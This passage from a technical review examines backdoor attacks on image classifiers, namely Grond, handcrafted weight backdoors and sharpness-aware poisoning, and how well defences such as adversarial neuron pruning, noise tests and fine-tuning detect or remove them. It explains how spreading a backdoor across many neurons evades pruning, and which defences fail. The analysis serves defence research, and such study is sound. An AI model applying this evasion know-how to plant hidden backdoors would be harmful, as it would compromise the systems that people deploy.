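The clean networks should have the same architecture and training settings as the backdoored ones, and the comparison needs more than one pair. Suppose clean networks misclassify 30% of images at some perturbation budget, with a standard deviation of five points between training runs. With ten networks of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5·√(2/10), or about 2.2 points, so the experiment could easily miss an error rate that is two or three points higher in the backdoored networks. The target class should vary as well, because perturbed clean networks also predict some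 classes more often than others.

The search must be strong enough to find any remaining sensitivity. A gradient search gets no signal from a completely silent neuron, so an attack might hide the sensitivity from the search without removing it. Researchers know the target class, so they can check for this by running another search, with the same budget, that directly rewards classifying clean images as that class. If this search succeeds much more often on the backdoored networks than on the clean ones, the sensitivity remains.

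*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends reporting what a defence does to a model without a backdoor. The same advice applies to tests of attacks, but of the three attack studies, only the one on Grond compares how a backdoored and a clean network respond to weight changes.

### Grond and pruning

Grond, an attack by Xu and Koffas, is designed to spread the backdoor over so many neurons that none stands out. It resisted ANP better than any of the twelve existing attacks in the same test. Among those twelve, Adap-Blend had the highest ASR after ANP, at 67.73%.

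| Training images poisoned | ASR before ANP | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.04% | 94.01% | 93.43% | 91.43% |
| 1% | 93.51% | 91.48% | 94.26% | 92.94% |
| 0.5% | 92.91% | 84.04% | 94.36% | 93.87% |

Reconstructive neuron pruning, which also changes the weights adversarially, left an ASR of at least 84.63% at all three poisoning rates.

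Grond's trigger is an invisible pattern that carries features of the target class, which could explain part of its resistance. AdvDoor, an existing attack, used the same trigger and target class, but ANP reduced its ASR to 28.83%. When Xu and Koffas added Grond's method of spreading the backdoor to AdvDoor, much more of the backdoor survived. The same addition clearly helped BadNets, the blended image attack, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, so the spreading contributes to resistance independently of Grond's trigger.

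It made little difference for WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp. Xu and Koffas suspect that these attacks change the image so little that they need prominent features inside the network to work at all. But Grond's trigger also changes the image very little, so that can't be the whole explanation. Grond may have an advantage because its trigger already resembles the target class, which lets the backdoor share neurons with ordinary recognition.

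Spreading a backdoor across more neurons can defeat ANP without making the network less sensitive. By the earlier estimate, an adversarial perturbation has the same effect when the same total slope of the loss is divided among more neurons. But ANP lowers each neuron's mask in proportion to that neuron's slope. If a neuron with a slope of 1 needs 100 rounds to fall below the pruning threshold, a neuron with a slope of 0.01 needs about 10,000. ANP runs for only 2,000 rounds, so it would leave the backdoor in place.

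The ANP results also cover only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ANP's default settings. Wu and Wang's results for the blended image showed that those settings matter a great deal. A version of ANP tuned to find many weakly sensitive neurons might do better against Grond, but it would probably also remove more neurons that the network needs.

### Grond and neuron noise

Xu and Koffas came closer to the 2021 experiment by adding noise to the weights and biases of the batch-normalisation layers, the parameters Wu and Wang perturb.

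| Noise limit | Clean network, accuracy | Grond network, accuracy | Grond network, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.76% | 94.16% | 98.04% |
| 0.1 | 94.54% | 93.88% | 97.99% |
| 0.2 | 93.82% | 93.18% | 96.22% |
| 0.3 | 91.21% | 90.05% | 99.08% |
| 0.4 | 85.65% | 88.33% | 99.42% |
| 0.5 | 82.43% | 84.30% | 99.74% |

The clean network and the Grond network lost accuracy at almost the same rate up to a noise limit of 0.3. At 0.4, the clean network had lost 9.1 points and the Grond network 5.8. If the noise was adversarial, this is evidence that the Grond network no longer fails sooner than a clean one.

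The noise was probably random. Xu and Koffas write only that they add noise within a fixed range. They mention no search, loss to maximise or number of steps in the main text or the appendix. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe BAN as optimising its noise, so they would presumably have said if they had optimised theirs. They also don't specify whether the limit on the noise is relative or absolute. An absolute change of 0.4 to a scale of 0.5 would be 80%, twice what Wu and Wang's perturbation allows at ε = 0.4.

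Random noise is a particularly poor test for this attack. Spreading the slope over more neurons weakens the effect of random noise but not that of an adversarial perturbation, so the attack could look much more robust in this test and still be just as sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

The ASR column shows that the trigger still works under noise, so the noise doesn't remove the backdoor. Wu and Wang instead studied how perturbations affect images without a trigger. A perturbation that pushed every image towards the target class would also raise the ASR, so a high ASR under noise is compatible with the effect they reported.

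The test does not include a count of clean errors by class, so the published figures do not show whether the errors all went to the target class, "bird", or were spread evenly. At a limit of 0.4, the Grond network misclassified 11.67% of clean images. If it labelled all of those images "bird" and still recognised every real bird, about 22% of its predictions would be "bird". If the errors were spread evenly, the share would be close to 10%.

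BAN would have tested the target-class claim much more directly, but Xu and Koffas didn't include it among the 17 defences they ran. All four researchers behind Grond had also worked on BAN. Xu and Koffas ran five other detectors on 20 Grond networks at each poisoning rate. The most that any detector found was five of the 20, and two detectors found none. These detectors are designed to reconstruct the trigger or its effect on the network's features, and none of them perturbs the neurons.

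Xu and Koffas used BAN's feature mask, without the perturbation, to compare the attacks. Grond's backdoor features were less prominent than those of WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp. This is only weak evidence that BAN would miss Grond, because BAN detected almost all BadNets networks even though its mask hardly isolated their backdoor features.

### Handcrafted backdoors and the Hessian

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) proposed changing a trained model's weights directly to avoid the side effects of training on poisoned data. They tested for several of these side effects, including sharpness.

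Hong and colleagues' sharpness test assumes that the defender knows the trigger. The defender computes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, once on clean images and once on the same images with the trigger. If both values are large and similar, the network probably has a backdoor. Hong and colleagues used small, fully connected networks and averaged each value over 100 random samples of 128 images.

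| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned network, clean images | Poisoned network, triggered images | Handcrafted network, clean images | Handcrafted network, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.42 | 0.77 | 2.60 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| SVHN, square | 30.86 | 15.31 | 33.87 | 17.91 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 | 33.03 | 34.06 | 10.58 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 35.70 | 10.40 | 33.81 | 1.21 |

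Hong and colleagues conclude that handcrafted models have smaller eigenvalues than poisoned ones "across the board". On triggered images this is true in four of the five rows, and the differences can be very large. The exception is the square trigger on SVHN, which they attribute to similar squares in the ordinary training images. In a second set of measurements, the handcrafted MNIST network with the checkerboard trigger also had the higher value, 2.51 against 1.52. Some averages are also unstable. The 17.91 in the table has a standard deviation of 49.57, so a few samples probably account for much of it.

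Sensitivity concerns the loss on clean images, where the handcrafted and poisoned networks hardly differ. All six SVHN values lie between 30.86 and 35.70. Karim and colleagues reported that poisoned networks are sharper on clean images than networks without a backdoor. If so, these handcrafted networks may be as sharp as the poisoned ones. The table includes no network without a backdoor, so it can't show whether the values for either kind are abnormal.

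A low value on triggered images may only mean that the network is very confident in the target class. As in the earlier two-class example, the curvature with respect to the scores is close to zero when the network is nearly certain. A handcrafted backdoor that gives the target class a probability of 0.9999 would have about a hundredth of the curvature of one that gives it 0.99. In that case, the difference between the networks is weak evidence of how they respond to neuron perturbations.

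Hong and colleagues changed the weights of their handcrafted models, but only by adding random noise or clipping large values. When they added enough Gaussian noise to lower clean accuracy by five points, the ASR was still at least 98% in every model. With clipping, it was at least 86%. Like the noise test on Grond, these tests show that the trigger keeps working after such changes, but they don't cover adversarial perturbations. Random noise remains a common check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) follows Hong and colleagues in testing its own backdoor with Gaussian noise.

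Their test closest to the target-class claim altered the images. For each of two datasets, they trained 20 clean networks from different random seeds, then backdoored ten by poisoning and ten by hand. When they searched for small changes to each image that would cause an error, the poisoned networks tended to misclassify the images as the target class, while the handcrafted networks showed no such bias.

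This comparison is better designed than most in this field because it uses ten networks of each kind. But it tests changes to individual images, and other studies disagree about whether even ordinary backdoors bias the resulting errors. A single change to the neurons that has to work on all images might still push errors towards the target class.

The handcrafted networks also did surprisingly well on the altered images. With a convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, they classified about 62% of those images correctly, compared with 15% for the poisoned networks. Such a large gap could mean that the edited weights give the search poor gradients, rather than that the networks are more robust. A search over neurons might fail for the same reason, so the additional search that rewards the target class is especially important for these models.

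A search over neurons can still defeat a backdoor written directly into the weights. ANP removed most of the effect of DFBA, another attack that edits weights without training. Hong and colleagues don't report a comparable test of their own attack.

### Sharpness-aware poisoning

*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack using poisoned images intended to work despite differences in how the victim trains the model. The attack seeks flatness in a different loss from the one that sharpness tests measure, so its name does not mean that it produces flatter models that evade those tests.

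He and colleagues want the attacker's loss, measured on triggered images labelled with the target class, to be low and to stay low when the weights shift. As they point out, sensitivity concerns a different loss, measured on clean images with their correct labels. Their evidence of a flatter landscape consists of pictures of the attacker's loss.

A backdoor can make a network more sensitive to weight perturbations on clean images even when those perturbations barely affect the attack. Suppose the true class leads the target class by 4 points on a clean image. Adding the trigger makes a backdoor neuron output 1, which raises the target's score by 10 points in one network and 20 in another.

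- **With the trigger:** the backdoor stops working when a weight change cuts the neuron's contribution to 4 points. That takes a reduction of 60% in one network and 80% in the other.
- **Without the trigger:** a perturbation misclassifies the image once the neuron's output reaches 0.4 in one network but only 0.2 in the other.

The stronger backdoor survives larger weight changes and is also easier to set off by accident. He and colleagues did not measure the clean loss in this way, so the example shows only that the two properties can coexist. The example agrees with a later result from Tan and colleagues, who found extremely high directional sharpness on clean data in a model attacked with this method.

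Training the victim's model with SAM, which favours flat regions, gives some idea of how much this backdoor depends on sharpness. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is the attack that He and colleagues extended.

| How the victim trains | ASR, Sleeper Agent | ASR, sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| SAM | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| Mix-Up (training on blends of images) | 69.7% | 76.5% |

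SAM lowered the ASR by about 12 points in both cases. The sharpness-aware version starts from a higher ASR but is no more resistant to a victim who flattens the model. Most of the backdoor survives SAM, so it doesn't depend on a sharp region of the loss landscape, at least not one sharp enough for SAM to avoid.

He et al. did not search over neurons. The only evidence of what such a search would show comes from Peng et al., who found that ANP barely weakened a backdoor of this kind. As with Grond, the neurons may no longer be sensitive, or ANP may have failed to find them. The high directional sharpness makes the second explanation more likely.

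### What the attacks require

Grond requires the attacker to control the training process as well as the data. Xu and Koffas tried to achieve the same effect with poisoned images alone. Their most effective version reached an ASR of 90.78%, but Zheng and colleagues' pruning method reduced it to 5.84%. A cloud provider or someone who publishes a finished model could use Grond, but as far as these experiments show, someone who can only add images to a public dataset could not.

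Grond networks lose little accuracy. They classified between 93.43% and 94.36% of clean images correctly, depending on the poisoning rate, while the clean network in the noise test reached 94.76%. A buyer would need a nearly identical clean model to notice the difference. The ASR before repair falls from 98.04% to 92.91% at the lowest poisoning rate, which is still high enough for most attackers.

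Handcrafting a backdoor requires access to the trained weights but not to the original training data. Hong and colleagues report an attack success rate of at least 96%, with clean accuracy falling by up to about three percentage points. For larger networks, they also adapted the trigger to the model, which left the attacker less freedom to choose it.

Sharpness-aware poisoning requires the least from the attacker, who changes only 1% of the training images and leaves the training to the victim, but it also gives the attacker less control over the result. On ResNet-18, He and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.1% at the larger of two limits on per-pixel changes, but only 49.3% when they halved the limit. These figures cover triggered images from a single class, so they measure a narrower backdoor than Grond's.

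It is unclear how well the attack transfers to other architectures. He and colleagues prepared the poisoned images with ResNet-18 and then trained other networks on them. For VGG-11, they report an ASR of 94.3% in one table and 37.4% in another, apparently under the same conditions.

### Defences against Grond

No later defence appears to have countered Grond. *SoK* lists it as hidden in the image, in the network's features and in its weights, citing earlier work rather than a new test. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, none of the nine repair methods that Xu and Koffas tried brought the attack success rate below 76%. On traffic signs, FT-SAM lowered it to 71.84%.

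The paper's appendix shows that the attack is less reliable on other networks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after two fine-tuning methods on CIFAR-10. I-BAU trains the model to resist changes to the image that mislead it. "Matched" means the attacker designed the trigger on the victim model's architecture, and "unmatched" means the attacker designed it on ResNet-18.

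| Victim's network | FT-SAM, matched | FT-SAM, unmatched | I-BAU, matched | I-BAU, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.14% | 78.42% | 76.51% | 14.53% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.91% | 23.88% | 54.76% | 48.14% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 90.14% | 2.17% | 97.21% | 91.67% |

Each network has at least one combination where a defence removes most of the backdoor. A defender could not rely on this, because the best method varies by network and the defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger. On large transformers, three fine-tuning methods left an ASR of at least 85% in every case. Xu and Koffas did not run Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on any of these architectures.

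A defender who trains the model themselves can also use confusion training, a method for finding poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images, with 671 false alarms. At 1%, it found only 208 of 500, with 6,690 false alarms. It also requires the training data, which a buyer of a finished Grond model normally wouldn't have.

Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any given defence, and that for any particular backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. They base this on how many weights an attacker can change freely and on a comparison with compiled software, in which no automatic tool can find every hidden function. This argument concerns backdoors in general and doesn't establish that an attacker can remove the sensitivity without unacceptable trade-offs.

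One proposed alternative is for suppliers to prove that they trained a model exactly as the customer specified. Such proofs are currently difficult because training hardware introduces small random differences, and checking the computation efficiently is an unsolved problem.
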